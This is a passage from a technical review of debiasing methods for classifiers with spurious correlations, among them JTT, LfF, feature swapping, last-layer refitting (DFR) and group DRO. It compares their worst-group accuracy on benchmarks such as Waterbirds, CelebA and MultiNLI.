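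More than half of JTT's error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. They are hard because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, so part of JTT's gain comes from correcting class imbalance.

They also replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0 percent. The benefit of the error set evidently comes from how many images it has from each group, not from which images they are.

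### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues trained two networks side by side in Learning from Failure (LfF), published in 2020. The first network is biased on purpose. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of the ordinary loss. With q = 0.5, an image that the network already classifies with p = 0.9 keeps 95 percent of its ordinary influence, and an image with p = 0.01 keeps 10 percent. The network therefore concentrates on what it found easy at the start, which is usually the spurious feature.

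The second network uses the ordinary loss, multiplied for each image by the weight

W(x) = L_B(x) / (L_B(x) + L_D(x))

where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the second network on that image. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 on two images. If the biased network gives the correct label of one a probability of 0.99, its loss there is 0.01 and the weight is 0.02. If it gives the correct label of the other a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6 and the weight is 0.9.

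On the coloured digits, with 99 percent of images in the matching colour, LfF reached 74.0 percent accuracy on an unbiased test set, compared with 50.3 percent for ordinary training. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with the ordinary loss, accuracy was only 49.9 percent, because a network that has partly learned the digits no longer separates the bias-conflicting images well enough.

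### Worst-group results and the remaining need for group labels

Nam and colleagues reported accuracy on unbiased and bias-conflicting test images. Liu and colleagues measured the worst-group accuracy of LfF along with that of JTT. They compared both with group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues that uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments they used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany the label "contradiction". The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

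| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the four datasets, JTT closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.0 points lower than ordinary training's on Waterbirds and 7.6 points lower on CelebA.

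Class imbalance explains the near tie on CivilComments more simply than the detection of spurious features does. The error set there consisted almost entirely of toxic comments, which appeared at about 8.5 times their normal rate whichever demographic group they mentioned, so JTT had in effect identified the rare class. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

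All these scores depend on a validation set with group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and 40.6 on CelebA, and LfF's fell to 44.1 and 24.4. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9 percent with 119 labelled images, but only 76.0 with half as many.

JTT requires choosing T, the number of epochs to train the first network. On Waterbirds, it worked well with T between 40 and 60 and less well outside that range. Updating the error set too often during the second training also lowered worst-group accuracy, which was 77.1 percent with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6 percent with one every 50. This is probably because hard images leave the set as soon as the second network fits them, and then lose their extra weight.

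### Varied examples against repeated ones

JTT may show a network the same 49 images of waterbirds on land 100 times per epoch. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, tested whether such repetition can make up for a lack of variety. They used Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which most images of a class have the same kind of visual distortion, such as frost.

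They varied two things separately. One was the pool of bias-conflicting images, which came from a dataset containing either 5 percent or 1 percent of them. The other was how often the network saw them, either 128 or 2 in each batch of 256, or about 50 and 1 percent. Accuracies on unbiased test images, in percent, are averages of three runs:

| Pool of bias-conflicting images | Share of each batch | Approximate draws per such image per epoch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
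|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 83.8 | 47.0 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.2 | 78.0 | 36.7 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 67.2 | 33.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 49.9 | 24.0 |

A few varied examples beat many repeats of a narrow set by 10.8 points on the digits and 3.6 on the distorted photographs. The gap on the digits is less certain because the runs with the wide pool and few draws had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while the standard deviations on the photographs were below one point.

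Over-sampling still raised accuracy in every comparison. With the narrow pool, it added 17.3 points on the digits and 9.1 on the photographs. With the wide pool, it added 5.8 and 10.3 points. Over-sampling the wide pool gave the best results.

Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the narrow pool's weakness to overfitting. If the few bias-conflicting images of a digit include no scribbled ones, a network that memorizes them may learn the digit's shape imperfectly. This is a reason repetition helps less than new images would, not evidence that it makes the features worse than ordinary training does. The narrow-pool results point the other way, since 50 draws per image beat one.

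All four settings train the features and the last layer jointly, so the experiment cannot separate the last layer's gain from the effect on the features. Colour matches the digit in 99 percent of images, so the last layer has a lot to correct and its gain could hide some harm to the features. Lee, Kim and colleagues did not refit the last layers on frozen backbones.

The comparison with long-tailed data is also loose, because a digit class with few bias-conflicting images still has thousands of bias-aligned ones that show its shape. Repeating the few may therefore do less damage than repeating the images of a tail class that has only five in total.

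### Making varied examples by swapping features

Lee, Kim and colleagues used those bias-aligned images to create variety. Their network has two backbones, one meant to compute core features z_i and the other to compute spurious features z_b. Each backbone has its own last layer, which takes both vectors joined together. The spurious side trains with LfF's biased loss and the core side with LfF's weights, and neither side's loss updates the other's backbone.

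After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the z_b vectors within each batch. The shape features of a 3 may then be paired with the colour features of a 7, and the core branch must still predict "3". Most shuffled pairs are bias-conflicting, and their shapes come from the large, varied majority group.

With 1 percent bias-conflicting images on Colored MNIST, ordinary training reached 52.1 percent. Separating the two kinds of features raised this to 74.0, and delayed shuffling raised it to 81.7. Shuffling from the start gave only 72.3, because the two vectors were not yet separate and a swapped vector carried parts of the wrong digit. On Biased FFHQ, a set of portraits in which most women are young and most men are old, accuracy at telling young from old faces rose from 56.9 to 63.9 percent. (For Corrupted CIFAR-10, the paper gives 36.5 percent in one table and 52.3 in another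 for what appears to be the same setting.)

Swapping helps with a spurious feature in roughly the way that pasting backgrounds helps with tail classes. Both add variety from images that re-sampling would show less often.

### Sharper biased networks and committees

Every method of this kind is limited by its first network. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that even LfF's biased network learns too much from the bias-conflicting images in its training set. When they removed 80 percent of these images by hand from the biased network's training set and trained LfF's second network on all the data as before, the second network's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 58.5 to 81.6 percent. When they also removed 80 percent of the bias-aligned images from the biased network's training set, accuracy fell to 63.2 percent, so the biased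 network also needs a variety of bias-aligned images to learn its bias.

Without group labels, they used a committee of five biased networks to choose which images to remove from the main biased network's training set. They trained each of the five for 1,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the main training. A committee network counted an image as bias-aligned if it gave the image's label a probability of at least 0.99. They removed an image if three or more of the five did not count it as bias-aligned.

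Five detector networks work better than one because each relies on different features. In portraits, one may use lips and another hairstyle to recognize gender. On a set of dogs and cats whose fur colour matches the label in 99 percent of images, LfF alone reached 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 77.0 percent when one detector was added and 81.5 percent with five. The standard deviation across runs fell from 6.6 points with one detector to 1.1 with five.

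The committee was less effective on photographs with more complicated biases. It removed almost 99 percent of the bias-conflicting images in Colored MNIST, but only about half of those in a set of photographs of people climbing, diving and doing other activities in typical places.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) trains the second network to agree with a group of biased classifiers on images where the classifiers are probably right and to disagree where they are probably wrong, so every image contributes to training.

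### Sampling by disagreement

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derived the sampling rule from an explicit goal. They minimize the larger of two average losses, one over the bias-aligned images and one over the bias-conflicting images. As long as the bias-conflicting images have the higher loss, this means training on them alone. Since nobody knows which images they are, the method estimates it from the biased network. If p_bias(x) is the probability that network gives to the label of image x, the chance of drawing x is

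r(x) = (1 − p_bias(x)) / Σ (1 − p_bias)

An image with p_bias = 0.05 is then 95 times as likely to appear as one with p_bias = 0.99.

The method also starts the second network from the biased network's parameters and alters the images with random crops, colours and rotations. Han and colleagues tested these parts separately on datasets with 0.5 percent bias-conflicting images. The Biased FFHQ figures are for bias-conflicting test images only:

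| Training | Colored MNIST | Biased FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Re-sampling only | 66.1 | 54.6 |
| Re-sampling, biased loss and altered images | 66.5 | 55.6 |
| Re-sampling, start from the biased network | 89.1 | 57.5 |
| All parts | 97.5 | 76.8 |

On the portraits, re-sampling alone did not improve on ordinary training. The large gain came only after adding the biased loss and the altered images to the other two parts. This agrees with the finding of Lee, Kim and colleagues that repeated examples need to be varied, although some of the gain comes from the biased loss, which improves detection.

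Starting the second stage from the biased network mattered most on the digits. Han and colleagues justify this choice with a derivation that holds only while the bias-conflicting images have the higher loss. The backbone also learns from the natural mix first and the re-sampled mix later, the order that worked best on long-tailed data. But the whole network keeps training in the second stage, so the result does not directly measure the features.

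### Detection after training has finished

JTT's stopping point is hard to choose without group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this choice by examining a fully trained network. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared feature that survives blurring, such as the background, and the rest by memorized details that blurring removes.

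On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7 percent of landbirds on water and 69.6 percent of waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3 percent of landbirds on land and 3.5 percent of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network so that flagged and unflagged images of each class formed four equally common groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent using the true groups.

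Of the 462 flagged images, 293 had matching backgrounds. These false alarms seem to matter for landbirds on water, though Kumar considers them fairly harmless. About two thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land. In the retraining mix, landbirds therefore still outnumber waterbirds on land by about 3 to 1, down from 62 to 1, and waterbirds outnumber landbirds on water by about 4 to 1, barely down from 5.7 to 1. The accuracies match this pattern. Accuracy rose 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but only 3.2 points for landbirds on water, from 77.8 to 81.0 percent. Using the true groups would have raised the latter to 89.7 percent.

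Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed, did not vary the amount of blur and did not compare the method with JTT under equal conditions. The method also assumes that the spurious feature survives blurring. A strong blur leaves the colour and layout of a background intact, but it would destroy a spurious texture, and the images that agree with the bias might then be the ones that flip.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) states that these methods are limited by how well the inferred bias matches what the second network tends to learn. Its own method takes candidate groupings partly from pretrained features, so it depends less on the features of the network it is correcting.

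### Mislabelled images

A wrong label also makes an image hard. Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, just as they do bias-conflicting ones. Suppose 1 percent of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds were labelled "waterbird" by mistake. These 35 images would be counted as waterbirds on land, the rarest group, which has 56 genuine images. Even correct background labels would not reveal the error.

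JTT would amplify the effect of label errors. If 1 percent of all Waterbirds labels were wrong and the first network predicted none of those wrong labels, the second network would train on 48 mislabelled images 100 times each per epoch, and they would make up about one in seven draws. LfF would give such images somewhat less emphasis at first. A mislabelled image's weight stays near one half while neither network can fit it, then rises towards 1 once the second network memorizes it.

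The error set on Waterbirds does not seem to contain many mislabelled images. If it did, replacing its images with random ones from the same groups should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The original experiments with JTT and LfF did not deliberately add wrong labels, so they don't show how much label noise the methods tolerate. Detection by memorization, as in Kumar's blur test or *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, should have the same problem with mislabelled images, because networks memorize them too.

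### Weaker biases than the benchmarks have

In the standard benchmarks, almost every image carries a feature that predicts its label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, asked whether this is realistic. They measure the strength of a bias feature by feature, as the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among images with that feature:

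strength of a = KL( P(y), P(y | a) )

Prevalence is the share of images that have any spurious feature with a strength above a chosen threshold. In Waterbirds, the strength is about 0.43 for land backgrounds and 0.96 for water backgrounds. Every image has one of these backgrounds, so the prevalence is 1 at a threshold of 0.1.

The prevalence at the same threshold was 0.08 and 0.15 for two real datasets, COCO and COMPAS. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS contains risk scores for reoffending and is known for bias against African Americans. A skateboard is a strong clue to who is in the picture, but most pictures have no skateboard, and its absence gives very little information. Most images in such data are neutral, meaning they have no strong spurious feature.

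Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST with these properties and tested LfF on them. Accuracies on balanced test images, in percent, were:

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | LfF |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, in nearly all images | 53.4 | 64.6 |
| Strong, in few images | 89.8 | 63.3 |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7 | 69.7 |
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 |

LfF helped only with the kind of bias found in the benchmarks. When the training data had no bias, it lowered accuracy by 24 points on the digit dataset and by 16 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. When few images have a spurious feature, the biased network learns to recognize the digits from the neutral images. Its loss on those images becomes small, so LfF gives them little weight, and the second network learns little from most of the useful data.

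The damage on unbiased data is the clearest sign so far that emphasizing hard examples can do harm by itself, because such data has no spurious link for the reweighting to correct. The damage could be in the backbone or in the last layer, and Kuang and colleagues did not refit the last layer to find out which.

JTT also had mixed results in their tests on real data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6 to 73.1 percent on CelebA, but lowered it from 76.4 to 73.0 percent on MultiNLI, where Liu and colleagues had found a gain.

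One remedy is to destroy the core feature before an image reaches the biased network, for example by cutting the picture into patches and shuffling them. The biased network can then learn colour but not shape. This raised LfF's accuracy on unbiased Colored MNIST from 70.2 to 93.2 percent, almost matching ordinary training. On unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10, however, LfF reached only 57.3 percent, against 67.9 for ordinary training. The remedy also requires knowing in advance that shape defines the label.

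## Measurements of how much debiasing comes from the last layer

JTT and LfF train the backbone and the last layer of their second network together, so their gains and losses could come from either part. Researchers in long-tailed recognition solved the same problem by freezing the backbone and refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues applied this approach to spurious features in 2022, and others have since used it to compare backbones trained in different ways.

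### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first trains a network normally on all the training data. It then discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. Land appears behind waterbirds as often as behind landbirds in this set, so the background no longer predicts the label and giving it weight doesn't help the new layer classify the birds.

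The held-out images for Waterbirds come from its validation set, which has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background. Kirichenko and colleagues keep all the waterbirds and draw 133 landbirds at random from each background, for a total of 532 images. Each image has 2,048 features, so many different last layers could fit all 532 images perfectly. For this reason, they add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They fit the layer ten times on different random draws and average the results. They tune only the strength of the penalty.

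These are the accuracies before and after refitting, in percent:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, DFR | Average, ordinary | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The backbone stays fixed, so the gains of 8.8 to 41.4 points in worst-group accuracy come entirely from changes to the last layer. Average accuracy falls because it weights groups by their share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps predict the label.

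DFR matched or beat group DRO's published results on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but trailed by 0.6 points on CelebA and 3.0 on MultiNLI. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. However, DFR also trains on the validation examples, which group DRO uses only to choose settings.

DFR takes its basic design from decoupled training. Like cRT, it freezes an ordinarily trained backbone and fits a new last layer. Unlike cRT, it balances groups rather than classes, uses new images rather than the training images, and discards surplus images rather than repeating rare ones. Kirichenko and colleagues ran cRT on the same problems and measured worst-group accuracy of 74.5 percent on Waterbirds, about the same as ordinary training, and 52.9 percent on CelebA. Learnable weight scaling was worse than no correction, at 40.0 and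 35.6 percent. It has one factor per class, so it can only make a whole class more or less likely, but Waterbirds needs a correction that changes sign with the background.

Refitting the last layer cannot always provide the whole correction. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, its answer matched the shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Training a network from the start on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced raised this to 81.4 percent. Refitting only the last layer of the original network on those images raised it to 34.0 percent, about a fifth of the gain from full training. When the training data mixed ordinary and altered images, full training reached 34.7 percent and refitting reached 30.6 percent, about two thirds of the gain.

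### DFR as a test of features

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that DFR assumes the backbone learns the core features even from biased data, and the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious feature. Refitting the last layer also tests this assumption, because no last layer could reach high worst-group accuracy on features that lacked the core information.

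Kirichenko and colleagues used it this way on coloured digits, sorted into five classes of two digits each. They varied the share of training images that had their class's usual colour and measured worst-group accuracy, in percent:

| Images in the usual colour | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

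Training without any link between colour and class gave 94.5 percent accuracy. With a 95 percent link, the features were nearly as good, although the network itself misclassified most of the worst group. With a 99.5 percent link, the features were noticeably worse but still held most of the information about shape.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result with photographs. They trained the backbone on data with all the minority groups removed, which for Waterbirds meant no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Refitting the last layer on group-balanced training images then raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9 to 89.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 21.7 to 89.0 percent on CelebA. A backbone evidently does not need bias-conflicting images to learn usable core features on these datasets.

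However, a high score after refitting does not show where the features came from. In another experiment, each image had a 0 or a 1 in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top halves alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves. This control reached 92.5 percent accuracy at telling 7s from 9s, 92.1 percent at telling coats from dresses, and 61.4 percent at telling cars from trucks. A network trained on both halves, with the top always matching the label, reached 99 percent on the digits but did about the same as the control on clothes and vehicles. When the top half matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of images, training on both halves beat the control on all three tasks.

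### Ordinary training against three robust methods

Later in 2022, Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to find out whether methods that raise worst-group accuracy do so by improving the features. They trained networks with ordinary training, class-balanced sampling, group-balanced sampling and group DRO, then froze every backbone and refitted its last layer in the same way. (They call the two sampling methods re-weighting, but their code draws classes or groups equally often.)

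Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) looks for the parameters that minimize

max over groups g of [ average loss on group g + C / √n_g ]

where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a setting. The second term allows for overfitting, which is usually worse in small groups. With C = 3, it adds 0.40 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.05 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps working on the small group even when its training loss is somewhat lower than the other's. In practice, the method keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest losses. This makes it a form of re-weighting in which the weights follow the losses rather than the group sizes.

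Izmailov and colleagues added two datasets to the four that Kirichenko and colleagues used. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, grouped by world region. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. Most patients with the condition already have a chest drain, the tube that treats it, so a network can learn to look for the tube. The CXR-14 training images have no group labels, which rules out the two methods that need them. Scores on this dataset are areas under the ROC curve.

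Each cell gives the worst-group score before and after refitting, in percent. "Stopped early" means that the researchers kept the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW | CXR-14 | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 31.4 → 41.6 | 68.8 → 71.6 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 |
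| Class-balanced | 65.4 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 30.5 → 40.9 | 71.3 → 72.5 | 68.0 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 78.5 |
| Class-balanced, stopped early | 74.5 → 89.1 | 76.8 → 89.6 | – | – | – | 78.9 → 76.9 |
| Group-balanced | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 31.2 → 41.1 | – | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 |
| Group-balanced, stopped early | 77.4 → 90.7 | 83.7 → 89.8 | – | – | – | 74.7 → 77.0 |
| Group DRO | 68.5 → 88.2 | 66.3 → 90.4 | 30.2 → 40.3 | – | 70.1 → 71.8 | 70.6 → 80.2 |
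| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 33.1 → 42.5 | – | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

Before last-layer refitting, group DRO with early stopping beat ordinary training by 21.8 points on Waterbirds and by an average of 19.1 points over the five datasets where both ran. After refitting, ordinary training was 1.2 points ahead on Waterbirds, and the average gap was 0.1 points. No robust method beat ordinary training by more than 1.7 points on any dataset after both were refitted. Almost all of group DRO's advantage was therefore in its last layer. That layer was already close to the best available, since refitting clearly improved the best group DRO runs only on FMOW. The test images in FMOW are newer than the training images, and the refit also used newer images.

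The same table gives the effect of re-balancing on the features, measured as the refitted score of a re-balanced backbone minus that of the ordinary one. For class-balanced sampling without early stopping, the effect ranged from −1.1 to +0.9 points over the six datasets and averaged −0.4. For group-balanced sampling, it averaged −1.0 over five datasets. So on these datasets re-balancing did not improve the features or visibly damage them. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, class-balanced sampling lowered scores by 4.3 points on ImageNet-LT and 7.5 on CIFAR-100-LT.

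Group-balanced sampling on CelebA may be an exception, because it lowered the refitted score by 4.0 points. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.9 points for ordinary training and 1.5 for group-balanced sampling, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The sampler drew each of the 1,387 blond men in the training set about 29 times per epoch, and early stopping removed the drop, which both suggest memorization. Memorization fits the Waterbirds results less well, because the sampler drew each waterbird on land about 21 times per epoch for 100 epochs and the refitted score did not fall.

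These experiments also help explain the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw when they balanced classes during long training. In Izmailov and colleagues' runs on CelebA, worst-group accuracy with class-balanced sampling was 76.8 percent at its best point and 46.1 percent at the end of training. After refitting the last layer, it was 89.6 percent at the best point and 88.3 percent at the end. The last layer had lost its correction by the end of training, but the features were almost as good as at the best point.

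Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also acted mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest accuracy afterward. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that such a penalty helps preserve the effect of class weights. It also suggests the effect is on the decisions rather than the features.

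Refitting can detect poor features, so close scores after refitting are evidence that the backbones' features are similar in quality. On FMOW, training with mixup lowered the refitted score to 30 percent, from 42 percent with unaltered images. On MultiNLI, replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Large, a larger and newer language model, raised it from 73.8 to 84.8 percent. Izmailov and colleagues also used ordinary training on 78 networks for Waterbirds, 78 for CelebA and 40 for FMOW. Networks with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The best, a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt, reached 97.2 percent on Waterbirds. On these benchmarks, the choice of backbone affected the features far more than the sampling rule did.

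### Pretraining as a possible explanation

All the networks in the table of robust methods started from pretrained weights, learned from ImageNet for the image networks and from books and Wikipedia for the language models. The long-tailed experiments that found damage to the features instead trained their backbones from scratch on ImageNet-LT or CIFAR-100-LT. A pretrained backbone may already have most of the features it needs, in which case re-balancing would do little damage.

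Results on Waterbirds strongly support the premise. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer with DFR. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2 percent, already higher than JTT's 86.7. Fine-tuning the backbone on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised it only to 92.9 percent. A ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset that includes many of the same bird species, scored 94.0 percent without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 94.3 percent with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

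Kirichenko and colleagues compared pretrained backbones with backbones trained from random starting weights. After refitting the last layer on validation data, they measured these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| How the backbone trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| On ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| On the dataset only | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| On ImageNet, then on the dataset | 92.9 | 88.3 |

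On Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, the results depended almost entirely on ImageNet pretraining. On CelebA, which has about 163,000, training from scratch produced good features. Training on the target dataset mattered even more for MultiNLI. With its last layer refitted, BERT-Base scored 37.4 percent before training on MultiNLI, only slightly better than guessing among three classes, and 73.8 percent afterward.

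If pretraining were the only protection, re-balancing should have done much more harm on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the backbone still had a lot to learn, than on Waterbirds. Class-balanced sampling lowered the refitted scores by 1.1 points on CelebA, 0.4 on MultiNLI and 0.7 on Waterbirds. Group-balanced sampling lowered them by 4.0 points on CelebA and 1.0 on MultiNLI, but raised the Waterbirds score by 0.2. Three of the four losses on CelebA and MultiNLI are worse than the corresponding change on Waterbirds, as the explanation predicts, but most of them are small enough to be noise.

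Pretraining may have protected the features, but this is an inference, because neither group of researchers compared sampling rules in networks trained from scratch. Other differences could also explain why long-tailed data gave worse results. The smallest class in ImageNet-LT has 5 images, while the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 and the smallest in CelebA has 1,387. A rare group also belongs to a class with many other members, so the 1,057 waterbirds on water can teach a backbone what waterbirds look like. DFR also fits the last layer to images that the backbone has never seen, whereas cRT reuses training images that the backbone may have memorized.

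CelebA would be a good dataset for separating these explanations, because a backbone can learn it well from scratch. Researchers could train networks from random weights with uniform and with group-balanced sampling, then refit the last layer of each on the same held-out images. If the re-balanced backbone performed much worse, pretraining would be the likely reason for the near ties.

### Twelve datasets and twenty methods

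In the broadest comparison, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 networks, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, online text, hospital notes and chest X-rays. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

They distinguish four kinds of mismatch between training and test data. Two are spurious correlation and class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance, some property, such as a negation word in a sentence or a patient's demographic group, is much rarer in the training data than in the test data, even within one class. Under attribute generalization, the test data have properties that never occurred in training, such as new backgrounds.

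Their main results come from the hardest setting, with no group labels for either the training or the validation data. Methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. The average worst-group accuracies over the 12 datasets, in percent, were:

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| LfF | 52.9 |
| Ordinary training | 59.9 |
| JTT | 60.1 |
| Class-balanced sampling throughout | 64.3 |
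| Group DRO, applied to classes | 64.5 |
| cRT | 66.1 |
| DFR | 66.2 |

The two methods that refit the last layer performed best, about 6 points above ordinary training and about 2 points above training the whole network with class-balanced sampling. The gain over ordinary training was very uneven across datasets. For cRT, four datasets with strong class imbalance accounted for 86 percent of the gain, and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, alone accounted for 44 percent.

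DFR's average score benefits from Waterbirds, whose validation set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each type of bird, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. DFR reached 89.0 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 76.3 for cRT. Without Waterbirds, DFR averages 64.2 percent and cRT 65.1.

JTT and LfF did badly in this setting. JTT beat ordinary training by 18.7 points on CheXpert but trailed it by 12.2 on CivilComments and 9.3 on CelebA. These scores may understate how good the methods can be. Even with group labels available, JTT reached only 72.0 percent on Waterbirds in Yang and colleagues' tests, against the 86.7 percent that Liu and colleagues reported. JTT is sensitive to its stopping point and repetition factor, and sixteen random trials may not have found good values for them.

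Yang and colleagues found a partial remedy for missing group labels. They chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. On average, this lost 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy compared with choosing by the test results, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 10.2 points.

They then separated the two parts of the network, as Kang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had done for long-tailed data. They trained the backbone with uniform sampling, balanced sampling or re-weighting, froze it, and trained the last layer with each of the same three rules. Averaged over the datasets of each kind, the changes from ordinary training in worst-group accuracy, in points, were:

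| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | +0.0 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, balancing the last layer gave large gains, but balancing the features changed almost nothing. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' results and extends them to medical data. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the features helped more than balancing the last layer. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary features are good enough only for certain kinds of mismatch.

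The evidence for that reversal is thin. Class-balanced sampling should have no effect on two of the 12 datasets, Living17 and ImageNetBG, because their classes are equal in size. Yet it scored 3.7 points higher than ordinary training on Living17 and 0.9 points higher on ImageNetBG. Differences in settings and random seeds can evidently produce gaps of this size, so they could explain a gain of 1.1 points averaged over only a few datasets. It is also unclear why balancing classes would help when the imbalance is in some other property.

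The −0.2 under class imbalance is consistent with the damage seen on long-tailed photographs. The class-imbalanced datasets here usually have two classes, with thousands of examples in the smaller one. CheXpert has roughly 17,000 images in its rare class, about 3,000 times as many as the smallest class in ImageNet-LT. Most of the backbones were also pretrained, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of rare-class size either.

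Yang and colleagues' tests of pretraining data show how much the benefit of refitting depends on the starting point. They used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and pretrained it on three collections of increasing size. The largest, SWAG, has 3.6 billion Instagram pictures labelled by their hashtags. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, without group labels, was:

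| Pretraining data | Ordinary training | DFR | Gain from refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.2 million images) | 49.4 | 81.2 | 31.8 |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 69.9 | 88.9 | 19.0 |
| SWAG (3.6 billion) | 82.7 | 88.6 | 5.9 |

Better pretraining left much less bias for a new last layer to remove. From the second collection to the third, the score from ordinary training rose by 12.8 points, while the refitted score barely changed. The network trained on SWAG may separate birds from backgrounds so clearly that ordinary training relies less on the background. This result comes from one dataset, and on CheXpert the larger collections made little difference after refitting.

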